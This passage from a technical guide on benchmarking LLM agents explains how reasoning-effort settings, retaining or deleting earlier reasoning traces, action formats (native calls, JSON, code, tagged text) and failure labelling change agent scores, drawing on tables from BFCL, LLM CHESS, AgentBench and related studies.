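The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 combinations include ties. Higher effort improved accuracy in the other 15. A split like this would be common if effort made no difference and each comparison were a coin flip. The evidence supports the claim that more effort did not reliably help these agents, but it doesn't show that more effort usually hurt them.

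Kapoor and colleagues compared no reasoning with "high" reasoning for three Claude models, but low with high for o4-mini, so the comparison covers two different changes. "High" meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens for the Claude models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the budgets behind its own levels. Agents also met barriers that reasoning could not fix, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks where the researchers looked for them.

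Effort has a much larger effect on logic puzzles. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested models on 300 puzzles of 20 types, including sudoku. With one attempt per puzzle, GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% with no reasoning, 2.3% at low effort, 9.3% at medium, 20.7% at high and 27.0% at the highest level. The 81-fold improvement reported in the paper is measured from a baseline of only one solved puzzle. These puzzles need long chains of deduction, which the model can work through in its reasoning trace without outside information.

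The highest setting also caused more technical failures. At that setting, 35% of GPT-5.2's single-attempt requests failed before returning an answer, all after one to four hours, which suggests a time limit on the server. The model solved 27% of all the puzzles but about 42% of those for which it returned an answer. The second figure probably overstates the model's ability, since requests for harder puzzles may take longer and so fail more often.

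Recording only a model's effort level can be misleading if reasoning is switched on separately. With extended thinking off, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3% of the puzzles in a single attempt, both at its default effort and at "max". With extended thinking on, it solved 27.3%.

### One attempt or no reasoning

In a "direct ask", Waugh's term for a single attempt at a puzzle, the model receives the board and must return a complete list of moves in one reply, though it may reason first. In the multi-turn condition, the model can make moves, check the board and start again. For example, if two shaded squares touch in a puzzle that doesn't allow it, the check shows which rule was broken and the model can correct the mistake.

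A single attempt is different from direct-answer prompting, because a model can reason for an hour before making a single attempt, or take hundreds of turns with reasoning off. For example, with extended thinking off, Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of 30 puzzles in a single attempt, but solved 30% of the same puzzles over multiple turns.

Two models with reasoning on attempted the same 84 puzzles in both conditions.

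| Model | One attempt | Multiple turns with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 20.2% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 28.6% | 33.3% |

Claude leads by seven puzzles when each model has one attempt, and GPT-5.2 leads by 19 when they can check their work. Both models reason in both columns, so someone who took "direct" to mean "without reasoning" would wrongly conclude that reasoning nearly tripled GPT-5.2's score. The increase came from letting it act, check and revise.

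The size of each gain is uncertain because these are single runs with many technical failures. Claude's gain is only four puzzles. On the original 30-puzzle set, half of its multi-turn runs ended in infrastructure errors, compared with 28% for GPT-5.2, so some of the difference between the models may come from interrupted runs.

### Keeping or dropping earlier reasoning

After each reply, the harness must also either keep the reasoning trace or drop it. Without the trace, the model still has its earlier actions and their results, but has to work out again why it chose those actions.

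*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on eight open models. It used the multi-turn part of BFCL, in which a user makes two to eight requests, each of which may need several tool calls. In one condition, the models kept all their reasoning. In another, the harness deleted the reasoning that came before the latest user request but kept the earlier actions and results. The table shows the share of sessions that passed, over three runs of each condition.

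| Model | All reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Baichuan-M2-32B has the highest score in one column and the lowest in the other. Model size doesn't predict the effect, since the three 32-billion-parameter models range from a 51-point loss to almost no change.

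A model's behaviour can change even when its success rate doesn't. On one task, Qwen3-8B needed 6 tool calls with its reasoning kept and 410 with it deleted. It passed both times, but would have failed the second attempt under an ordinary limit on actions. Changing the policy partway through can be worse than deleting all the reasoning. Deleting only the first 40% of the reasoning history raised the share of R1-Distill-14B's sessions with a repeated identical call from 17% to 66%, compared with 23% under full deletion.

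Results for the same model don't always agree. Liu, Qian and colleagues (*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, 2026) also tested Qwen3-8B on multi-turn BFCL and found that keeping its reasoning raised the score by roughly 3% to 5%. Li, Jia and colleagues' confidence interval puts the benefit at 2.2 points at most. The disagreement could come from random seeds, which moved multi-turn scores by up to about 3% in the first study, or from differences between the two harnesses. Small samples can also distort results. In an earlier 40-task test, deleting GLM-Z1-32B's reasoning lowered its score by ten points, but the loss was 1.3 points on all 794 tasks.

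The largest published gains outside the Baichuan and GLM results come from a developer testing its own model. MiniMax (2025) reports that keeping earlier reasoning raised its M2 model's score from 64 to 87 on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, and from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, a web-research test. The gain on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, was much smaller, from 67.2 to 69.4. MiniMax published the figures because many users were accidentally dropping the reasoning by using an interface that could not send it back to the model.

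MiniMax designed M2 to carry its full reasoning forward, according to its technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). Mouseli and Moayedi note that Qwen3's default template removes earlier reasoning. This suggests that models do best with the kind of history their developers intended, much as they do best with a familiar action format. This explanation fits M2's large loss and Qwen3's small changes, but nobody has tested it by training the same model both ways.

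The kind of task may matter too. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), which tests open-ended conversation, keeping Qwen3.8-Flash's earlier reasoning lowered its average result in three of four environments and raised it in the fourth. Someone talking to the model can change direction and make an old plan unhelpful.

Using each provider's default for handling earlier reasoning doesn't treat models equally. According to Li, Jia and colleagues, OpenAI recommends carrying reasoning forward, while Anthropic's servers strip it from older turns but require it within the current series of tool calls. Google warns that results may get worse without it, and DeepSeek advises discarding it. A benchmark's own code can override these practices, as the official τ²-bench code does by removing all earlier reasoning. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing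 on Text Intelligence* (2026) found that this lowered scores by 3 to 5 points compared with keeping the latest turn's reasoning. Its final scores were measured with that reasoning kept, so they aren't directly comparable with scores from the official code.

Earlier reasoning can also affect a model's direct answers. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 decisions from episodes in which Qwen3.5-9B had reasoned, then made it choose the next command directly. The model broke the rule about locked files 39 times when the prompt contained only its past commands and their results, and 5 times when the prompt also included its past reasoning. The model did better partly because it attempted fewer moves. Still, an evaluator who turns reasoning off partway through an episode should remove the old traces. That may not be enough, because most of the model's visible replies also contained a short note of its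 reasoning.

### Settings to fix and record

The reasoning setting that an evaluator requests may not reach the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that LiteLLM, the software they used to send requests to different companies' models, did not at first support reasoning for GPT-5. A simple check is to compare the number of reasoning tokens at "low" and "high". OpenAI reports this number, although it shows users only summaries of the reasoning itself, according to *Beyond Training*. If the number hardly changes, the setting may not be working, or the task may prompt little reasoning at either setting.

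Token limits need similar care. Mouseli and Moayedi limited Qwen3-8B to 4,000 tokens per reply in their main tests, and between 2.0% and 6.9% of reasoning turns across those runs reached the limit before the trace ended. When this happened, the researchers closed the trace and asked the model for a command. A harness that stopped at the limit would have recorded an empty reply, which looks like a format failure.

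The evaluator should fix the following settings before the test and publish them with the scores.

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Reasoning switch | On, off or left to the model, separately from the effort level |
| Effort level | The exact label, any token budget behind it, and the reasoning tokens used per turn |
| Token limit | The limit per reply, whether it includes the trace, how many replies reached it, and what the harness did next |
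| Time limit | The limit per request and the number of requests that failed without an answer |
| Earlier reasoning | Whether the harness keeps all of it, only the latest part or none, and whether the provider removes any |
| Direct-answer method | An instruction in the prompt, an off switch, or a reply that the harness starts |
| Attempts and feedback | Whether the model answers once or can act, see the result and revise |

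These settings are easy to hold constant when comparing two prompts on one model. Across models, the same label may stand for different amounts of reasoning, and a rule about history that suits one model may severely lower another's score. If the budget allows only one extra test, running each model with its earlier reasoning kept and then with it deleted would reveal a dependence as large as Baichuan's. Li, Jia and colleagues suggest 200 tasks per condition for this check, which gives a margin of error of about ten points.

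## Choosing the form in which the model must act

An evaluator also has to choose the format in which the model writes its actions. A model playing chess that answers "1...e5" makes a sound move under one format and forfeits under another. In published comparisons, changing the format has moved a model's score by between 0 and 90 percentage points, and the studies reach different conclusions about which format works best.

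### One chess move in five formats

The table shows how a model might move its king's pawn in each main format. JSON is a standard data notation in which every value follows a label.

| Format | What the model writes | How the software reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Native function call | A call to `make_move` with the argument `e7e5`, in the syntax its developer trained it to use | The software that serves the model turns the call into a structured record |
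| JSON written as text | `{"action": "make_move", "move": "e7e5"}` | The parser decodes the reply as JSON |
| Tagged text | `I'll contest the centre. <action>make_move e7e5</action>` | The parser takes what is between the tags and ignores the rest |
| Executable code | `make_move("e7e5")` | The harness runs the reply as a program |
| Plain language | `Move the pawn on e7 to e5.` | The parser looks for agreed words, or a second model interprets the sentence |

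Native function calling seems the safest choice because the harness receives the tool's name and arguments already separated, but it depends on the serving software. The model still writes each call as text in a syntax particular to its family, and the software has to recognise that syntax. When it doesn't, according to LiveKit, whose software runs voice agents, the call passes through as an ordinary message and the agent reads the tag aloud. On a benchmark, the same fault would look like a format failure by the model.

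The text formats work with any model, including those with no native interface. Tagged text also lets the model write freely around its action. An example in XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* starts with "I will call a tool now" and continues with a tagged request for the weather in San Francisco. XGrammar is software that restricts a model's output to a given format, which prevents malformed calls but not badly chosen ones.

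Code lets a model take several actions in one reply. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks for the circumference of one shape and the area of another. A model using JSON writes two calls, while a model using Python can call both functions in one short script. When a task needs many calls, this difference can determine whether the model succeeds. On a task that needed 100 calls, Claude Sonnet 5 issued all of them through Python but never did so in JSON, although GPT-5.6-Sol could issue them all in JSON. If a benchmark limits turns, a model that writes code may also get more done before it reaches the limit.

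### How a format can change the score

Format may affect scores because models are usually trained on some formats far more than others. *MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark of real-world tools, found an especially large effect for Claude Sonnet 4. With a small set of tools, the model scored 62.3 using native function calls and 35.6 when the tool descriptions and call format were in the prompt. In a more complex setting, the same change lowered its score from 62.4 to 15.1. The paper attributes these drops to a mismatch with the templates used in the model's training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, by contrast, gained one or two points from the change.

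Much of Claude's loss coincided with Claude inventing the tool's response instead of waiting for it. This is easy to do in a text format because the model can keep writing after its call. A harness that cut the reply off at the end of the call might have prevented some of the loss.

Training on native calls doesn't guarantee that a model does best with them. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) found that two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, were more accurate when the function descriptions were in the prompt. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) reports a similar pattern and attributes it to the rigid native format, although the paper also presents its own prompt-based method. One possible reason is that small models have had too little training on native calls to use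 them reliably.

The native interface can still help the same small model in other ways. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on tasks about tables. The share of episodes that ended because the model had used up its allowance of calls was 61% with plain-text calls and only 8% with native calls. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy on the table tasks rose from 46% to 63% with the native interface.

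A format can also require details that have nothing to do with the task. For example, *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) describes a scorer that rejects an otherwise identical call if the model writes `function_name` instead of `name`. Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, suggest that producing the right syntax also leaves the model less capacity to choose the right action. They cite an experiment by Tam and colleagues in which requiring JSON lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 27.3 points. If they are right, a format can make a model's decisions worse even when every reply is parsed successfully.

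Escaping causes a more mechanical error. Some characters have a special meaning inside a format, so the model must write them in a coded form. Inside a JSON string, for example, a line break becomes `\n`. Patel and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers compared JSON calls with Python scripts for 14 models on 309 tasks from BFCL, the Berkeley tool-use leaderboard. Three models wrote `\n` as two ordinary characters where the script needed a real line break. Python then stopped with a syntax error, and the model scored zero on the task.

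| Model | JSON calls | Python scripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Average of the other 11 models | 78.0% | 82.3% |

These errors are enough to reverse rankings. GPT-4o leads GPT-5.6-Sol by 10 points with JSON calls and trails it by 28 with Python.

The prompt included an instruction to use real line breaks, and the same prompt worked for the older and smaller GPT-5-nano. Patel and colleagues conclude that the three models lack a capability. Their other tests suggest that the problem is narrower, at least for GPT-5.4-mini. With Python, it solved all 32 tasks that needed many independent calls, and it did slightly better than with JSON on tasks that needed a chain of calls. In the printed examples from those tests, the model passes its script directly to a Python tool. In the main test, it has to put the script inside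 a shell command, which adds another layer of quotation marks. GPT-4.1, however, also did poorly with Python on the chained tasks, scoring 40.4%, compared with 98.1% with JSON.

The last problem is that a strict output format can leave the model no room to reason. If the whole reply must be `{"move": "e7e5"}`, a model without a separate reasoning space has to choose a move immediately. *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (2025) tested GPT-4o on an earlier version of BFCL. In function-calling mode, a chain-of-thought prompt raised the score from 74.8 to 78.8. In prompt mode, where the model could write text around its call, the same kind of prompt raised the score only from 78.5 to 78.7. The model may already have been using that text to reason without being asked, but the scores alone can't show this.

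An evaluator who wants JSON can add a field for reasoning, as long as it comes before the field for the move. Reasoning models need this field less.

### What happened when the chess benchmark changed its format

LLM CHESS tests a simple command format and several variations of it. The model uses the three commands described earlier and has up to 10 turns to complete each chess move, with 3 attempts at each turn. A game that reaches 100 moves is a draw. Each model played 30 games against the random opponent because Kolasani and colleagues first wanted to see whether models could finish a game.

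Many models could not do this. Instruction failures, in which the model ran out of turns or attempts, ended 71.9% of games for non-reasoning models and 24.4% for reasoning models. These averages cover 44 models and exclude another 35 that lost every game this way, so the rate across all the models was higher. Most of the 35 used up their attempts, but Claude 3 Haiku reached the turn limit in 90% of its games, which usually means that a model keeps retrieving the board and the legal moves without making a move.

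These failures hid some of the models' chess skill. In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini each proposed a reply, and a non-reasoning model from the GPT-4.1 family wrote the final one. The share of games that finished normally rose from 62.4% for DeepSeek-R1 alone to 100%, and the score rose from 32.3% to 62.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of DeepSeek-R1, the score rose from 41.9% to 78.9%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 43.8% and 30.4% alone, so the reasoning models probably supplied most of the good moves.

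However, format doesn't explain the whole gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models. A version of GPT-4o had no instruction failures in its 30 games but won only one and drew 27. The reasoning model o3, at medium effort, won all 30.

Kolasani and colleagues then varied the set-up for two reasoning models at low effort, again with 30 games per setting.

| Set-up | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
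| Default, with three commands and a board drawn in chess symbols | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| Board always in the prompt | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 93.3% | 68.3% |
| Both in the prompt, with `make_move` as the only command | 96.7% | 71.7% |
| Board drawn in letters | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Board in FEN, a one-line notation for chess positions | 95.0% | 63.3% |
| Board in FEN, with no way to see the legal moves | 86.7% | 36.7% |

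When `make_move` is the only command, a chess move takes one turn unless the model makes a mistake. This set-up raised o4-mini's score by 23 points and Grok 3 Mini's by 10, although a 10-point change over 30 games could be chance. Neither model had a single instruction failure in the default set-up, even over more games, so the gains didn't come from fewer unreadable replies. Kolasani and colleagues think the models struggled to choose the action they needed. Seeing the board and legal moves every turn may also have helped them choose better moves.

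Changing the board from chess symbols to FEN helped o4-mini almost as much, raising its score by 22 points, but changed Grok 3 Mini's by less than two. Apparently o4-mini had trouble reading the original diagram and Grok 3 Mini did not. Its lead over Grok 3 Mini was 12 points in the default set-up, 25 with only `make_move`, and 32 with FEN.

In the last row, both models did worse without the list of legal moves than in the other FEN games, o4-mini by 8 points and Grok 3 Mini by 27. These games also switched from the default diagram of symbols to FEN, because the diagram doesn't show everything a player needs to work out the legal moves. The paper's main text compares them with the default instead, where removing the list seems to help o4-mini and hurt Grok 3 Mini.

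### Why other comparisons disagree

Several other studies compare native function calls with an alternative. Johnson and colleagues tested a plain-language format of their own design. In *CaveAgent*, Ran, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, in which the model acts by writing Python. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) ran GPT-4o both with native calls, labelled "Tools", and with the tool descriptions and output format in the prompt. The table also includes the opposite result from MCPVerse.

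| Study | Alternative to native calls | Test | Result with the alternative | Testing their own method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Plain language | Choosing tools, ten models | Rose from 69.1% to 87.5% | Yes |
| Ran and colleagues | Python code with stored variables | τ²-bench, six models in two domains | Higher in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 13.5 points | Yes |
| Elder and colleagues | Text, GPT-4o only | Tasks with seven general tools | 3% completed either way | No |
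| Elder and colleagues | Text, GPT-4o only | Tasks with many specific tools | Rose from 0% to 9% | No |
| *MCPVerse* | Text, Claude Sonnet 4 | Real-world tools | Fell by 27 and 47 points | No |

The plain-language prompt asks the model to think about which tools are relevant, then write every tool's name followed by YES or NO. A customer-service model might write "Talk to a Human – YES" and "Past Purchases – NO". All ten models scored higher with this format than with native tool calls. Kimi K2's score rose from 40% to 90%, while GPT-5's rose only from 86% to 92%.

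The format is only one of the things that changed. Asking for a decision on every tool makes the model consider each one, and choosing tools in a separate step frees it from writing a reply to the customer at the same time. Johnson and colleagues list both among their possible explanations. The 6,400 trials come from only 32 different user messages, half to a music venue and half to a mental health service. When another model reworded the prompts, the gain fell from 21.2 points to 15.4.

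Claude Sonnet 4 gained about 9 points in this study but lost 27 or more in MCPVerse. The plain-language test was a single turn with no arguments to fill in and no tool responses, so the model had no occasion to invent a tool response. A format that works well for picking items from a short list may not work for a long series of dependent calls.

Ran and colleagues' results come from an interactive benchmark. The largest gains were in the retail tasks, where Qwen3-Coder rose from 41.2% to 54.7% and Kimi K2 from 60.8% to 71.3%. But they ran each setting only three times, and they estimate that only 5 of the 12 differences are more than twice the run-to-run noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear change in either domain. They also ran five of the six models with reasoning off, so the gains may not carry over to reasoning models. In earlier tests on the original τ-bench, native function calling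 beat the text formats.

Besides changing the action format, CaveAgent keeps Python variables from one turn to the next. Ran and colleagues separated the two effects on 30 stock-market data tasks. For analysis tasks, success rose from 10% with JSON calls to 100% with code, and stored variables added nothing. For charts, code alone raised success only from 30% to 40%, but adding a way to pass stored data in and out raised it to 90%. The τ²-bench comparison doesn't separate these effects, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from writing actions as code.

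In Live API-Bench, the effect of the form of action depends on the metric. The benchmark turns database questions into series of tool calls. It scores tool choice and arguments with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing items.

| GPT-4o | Tool choice (F1) | Arguments (F1) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven general tools, text | 0.20 | 0.71 | 3% |
| Seven general tools, native | 0.66 | 0.42 | 3% |
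| Many specific tools, text | 0.40 | 0.46 | 9% |
| Many specific tools, native | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0% |

With the seven general tools, GPT-4o scored higher on tool choice and lower on arguments when it used native calls. The argument score counts only calls for which the model chose the right tool, so the 0.71 and the 0.42 describe different sets of calls. With the specific tools, native calls produced the better argument score but no completed tasks. Neither partial score reliably predicts which format will complete the task.

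### The two modes of the Berkeley leaderboard

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is unusual in offering both kinds of interface as standard. In function-calling mode, the model uses its native interface, while in prompt mode it gets the function descriptions in the prompt and writes its call as text. The scorer breaks each call into its parts and compares them with the expected call, so it doesn't need to run the function.

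Prompt mode still favours one notation. *Notation Matters* (2026), which adapted the benchmark to other notations, found that the multi-turn scorer accepts only Python-style calls. A comparison of the two modes therefore compares native calls with only one text format.

The better mode can also depend on the task. In the EngGPT2 comparison, GPT-5 nano did better in prompt mode on simple tasks and much better in function-calling mode on multi-turn ones. The explanation given for the simple-task result is that the model could solve some maths problems without calling a function, which BFCL counts as wrong. Its lower function-calling score on simple tasks therefore partly reflects BFCL's requirement to call a function rather than an inability to do so.

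A single instruction can matter as much as the choice of mode. In Ran and colleagues' tests on BFCL's single-turn tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53.1% with native calls because it tended to make calls one at a time when the task required several at once. An explicit instruction to make them in parallel raised the score to 86.9%. CaveAgent reached 94.0% without that instruction, which was 41 points above native calls without the instruction and 7 points above native calls with it. Code did not improve the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro on these tasks.

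The fourth version of BFCL added tests of web search, memory and format sensitivity, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. The leaderboard reports format sensitivity separately and leaves it out of the overall score, so a model can rank highly overall even if its performance depends heavily on the format.

### Choosing a format and deciding when to run two

To predict how a model will perform in a particular product, the evaluator should use that product's format, even if it puts some models at a disadvantage, because the format's difficulty is part of what the test should measure.

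If the aim is to measure skill at the task, native function calling is a reasonable first choice for models that support it, provided the evaluator checks a few raw replies to confirm the serving software reads them correctly. Tagged text is a good alternative because it leaves room for reasoning and works with any model. Code suits tasks with many dependent calls or large amounts of data, though Ran and colleagues themselves recommend JSON calls for short, single-turn requests. Plain language is most promising when the model only has to choose from a short list.

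Some precautions take little effort in any format. The harness should let the model reason before it acts, and should stop the reply where the action ends. It should pass scripts directly to the program that runs them, without extra layers of quotation marks. If the benchmark isn't meant to test looking up information, the harness can put that information in the prompt, as the chess benchmark did with the board and the legal moves. Software that forces replies to fit the format can prevent malformed calls, but Elder and colleagues cite evidence that it can also impair reasoning.

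Testing in a second format is most useful when the models come from different developers, when their scores are close, or when one model produces many more unreadable replies than the others. Running every model on the same sample of tasks in both formats would be enough to reveal effects as large as those for GPT-4o on BFCL or Claude Sonnet 4 on MCPVerse. Both formats should give the model the same information and the same number of actions. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the effects of those differences with the effect of the format, as it did in the chess games without legal moves.

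A ranking is more credible if the models keep the same order in both formats. If the order changes, the evaluator should publish both sets of scores. Reporting only each model's better score, as the EngGPT2 comparison did, is a fair way to estimate what a model can do, but it gives models that support both formats two chances to score well and the others only one.

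## Counting and classifying replies that cannot be used

If the harness saves every raw reply, an evaluator can work out afterwards why a model failed. To do this, the evaluator has to label both turns and episodes, since an episode can contain many failed turns and still succeed.

### Labelling each failed turn

The simplest procedure is to label each failed turn by the first check it fails, taking the checks in the order the harness applies them.

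1. Did a complete reply arrive? If the server timed out or the test machine crashed, the turn is an infrastructure failure. If the reply stopped at a token limit, it is a truncated reply.
2. Does the reply attempt an action? If not, the action is missing.
3. Can the parser extract the action? If not, the action is unreadable.
4. Do the action's name and arguments fit the definition the model received? If not, the turn has a wrong argument.
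5. Does the environment allow the action in its current state? If not, the action is forbidden.

Missing and unreadable actions are format failures, while a forbidden action is an invalid action in the strict sense. Wrong arguments need their own label because some studies count them as format errors and others don't. A reply that passes all five checks may still be a bad move.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Replan for Error Recovery*, tested models that control a simulated robot arm through one function, which takes an action (`pick`, `place`, `home` or `done`), the name of an object or container, and a point in the camera image. The examples below use this function.

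| Label | Example | Planning error it may hide | Software fault it may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing action | "I'll pick up the stapler", with no function call | The model doesn't know what to do next, or thinks it has finished | The serving software passed a real call through as ordinary text |
| Unreadable action | A call to pick up the stapler with its closing bracket missing | Usually none, since a person can see what the model meant | The parser rejects a harmless variation |
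| Wrong argument | `pick` and "stapler", with no point in the image | The model can't locate the stapler | The definition is unclear or demands an irrelevant detail |
| Forbidden action | `pick` while the gripper already holds something | The model has lost track of the situation | The parser took a command from the model's reasoning instead of its final choice |

Reading a sample of raw replies under each label is the best way to learn which explanation applies. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) prints two database episodes that show why. The model had to put each database command in a markdown code block, and any reply that broke the required pattern failed the task immediately. One episode failed purely on format, because the model wrote a correct command to record a membership payment but left out the code block.

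In the other episode, the model had to delete package records. After an error, it put two commands in one reply, which the instructions forbade. Zheng and colleagues give this as the reason it failed, but the transcript shows that the database accepted the reply. The episode ended one turn later, when the model said it was done but left out the required "Final Answer:" line. The missing line is the more likely cause, and an evaluator who trusted the published explanation would try to fix the wrong problem.

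Forbidden actions are more likely to reflect poor planning, especially once a model knows the format well. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, trained pairs of Llama 3.1-8B agents to solve a puzzle in which each agent knows only some of the rules about where objects belong. When no extra software filtered the agents' moves, format errors affected at most 0.59% of steps, so a better parser would have made almost no difference. In up to 10.8% of steps, an agent tried to take an object from a place that didn't contain it, and in 19% to 28%, an agent misunderstood a rule.

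### Labelling each failed episode

The five endings in AgentBench are a good starting point for classifying whole episodes. "Completed" means the episode ended normally. "Invalid format" means a reply broke the format, and "invalid action" means a reply chose an action that wasn't available. "Task limit" means the model ran out of turns or kept repeating itself, and "context limit" means the record grew too long for the model to read.

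Liu and colleagues reported how often each ending occurred across the 27 models they tested in 2023.

| Environment | Completed | Invalid format | Invalid action | Task limit | Context limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.9% | 0.1% |
| Database | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 2.0% |
| Card game | 51.2% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
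| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 3.5% |
| Household chores | 13.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% | 0.7% |
| Web shopping | 54.9% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Web browsing | 56.6% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 35.0% | 0.0% |

These figures are dated, since most of the models were far weaker than current ones, but they show how much the labels depend on the harness. The database test had a strict format check and allowed no retries, and more than half of its episodes ended in a format failure. Liu and colleagues suggest that some models used a similar format they had seen in training instead of the required one.

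The zeros are also suspicious, because several of the 27 models solved no household tasks and at least one model should have written an unreadable reply there. The household harness probably labelled any text that didn't match an available command as an invalid action. If so, the 64.1% includes some format failures, and the shares aren't comparable between environments.

A "completed" episode isn't necessarily successful either. In the operating system test, 75.0% of episodes ended normally, but the average success rate was only 10.8%. Evaluators should therefore split completed episodes into right and wrong answers, and check some of the wrong ones. In one episode that Zheng and colleagues print, the model had to list ten insurance policies. Its first query returned only four, but its second appears to match the request, and the model copied the ten rows exactly. The benchmark still marked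 the answer wrong. They attribute this to the faulty first query, although the scoring code compares only the submitted answer with the answer key. The cause seems at least as likely to be a mistake in the key or an arbitrary order among policies with the same date.

The way an episode ends may also reveal little about the cause. A model that reaches the turn limit may have planned badly or spent most of its turns on unreadable replies. In another episode from LifelongAgentBench, the model correctly raised some security guards' pay, then ran out of turns because it checked the result instead of submitting an answer. In a Linux task, a command that listed every file on the machine produced over four million characters and exceeded the context limit. The command was a poor choice, but a harness that shortened long outputs would have let the model continue.

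For each failed episode, the evaluator should record how it ended, the label of the first failed turn, and the number of turns with each label. Infrastructure failures need their own category of ending, as in LifelongAgentBench, because a crashed container or a graphics card that runs out of memory is not evidence about the model's skill.

### How small failure rates add up

The earlier estimates for 5-turn and 35-turn episodes come from a simple formula. If each reply has a probability p of being unreadable, independently of the others, an episode of n turns avoids unreadable replies with probability

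(1 − p)ⁿ

If each reply independently has a 2% chance of being unreadable, the chance that all 40 replies in an episode are readable is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. If one unreadable reply ends the episode, the model can't score above 45%, however skilled it is. A model that would otherwise solve 90% of the tasks scores about 40%, well below a model that solves 60% and always writes readable replies. For 95% of 40-turn episodes to contain no unreadable replies, at most about one reply in 780 could be unreadable.

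In a multi-stage test, formatting failures lower completion rates most in the later stages. If the 40 turns form four stages of ten, a model that otherwise plays perfectly finishes the first stage 82% of the time, the second 67%, the third 55% and the fourth 45%. An evaluator with only these figures might conclude that the later stages were harder or that the model was poor at long-term planning, even though every failure came from formatting.

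Partial credit reduces the loss. If each stage is worth a quarter of the score, the same player averages 62% instead of 45%. Starting each stage from a saved position helps more, because an early failure can't block the later stages. The player then scores 82% on every stage. Wang and colleagues use saved positions, starting a third of their episodes at the beginning of a task, a third partway through and a third just after a mistake.

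Their results also show how much scores can depend on partial credit. They call a task short if it has at most ten subtasks. Qwen3.8-Max succeeded on 65.4% of short tasks and 45.0% of long ones, but it completed nearly the same share of subtasks in both, 83.3% and 82.1%. Long tasks gave it more chances to miss a subtask. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, succeeded about equally often on short and long tasks.

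When unusable replies cluster in a few episodes, the formula overestimates how many episodes contain one. In the same study, RoboBrain2.5-8B produced 608 unusable replies over 1,503 episodes. If these had been scattered at random, they would have appeared in roughly 500 episodes, but they appeared in only 77. A rule that ended an episode at the first unusable reply would therefore have stopped about 5% of this model's episodes, not 33%.

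### What recent tests have measured

A reply is "unusable" here if its call is missing or unreadable, or has a wrong argument. Wang and colleagues let episodes continue after such replies, so their data show whether models recover. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Unusable replies | Episodes with at least one | Episodes with a usable reply afterwards | Episodes in which the model later changed the scene | Episodes with no usable reply afterwards |
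|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 824 | 499 | 489 | 477 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4,257 | 1,351 | 1,351 | 404 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 4,459 | 1,304 | 1,244 | 1,127 | 60 |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 608 | 77 | 39 | 35 | 38 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 998 | 368 | 309 | 21 | 59 |

Qwen3-VL-2B made a format error in 90% of its episodes and returned to a valid format in all of those episodes. No model became permanently unreadable in more than 60 of the 1,503 episodes (4.0%). That label does not always mean the model kept failing, since each of GPT-5.6 Sol's five cases contains a single bad reply with nothing after it.

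A model can return to a valid format and still make no progress. In 947 of its 1,351 affected episodes, Qwen3-VL-2B wrote a usable call after its error but never changed the scene. The calls may have been forbidden, or the model may have declared the task finished.

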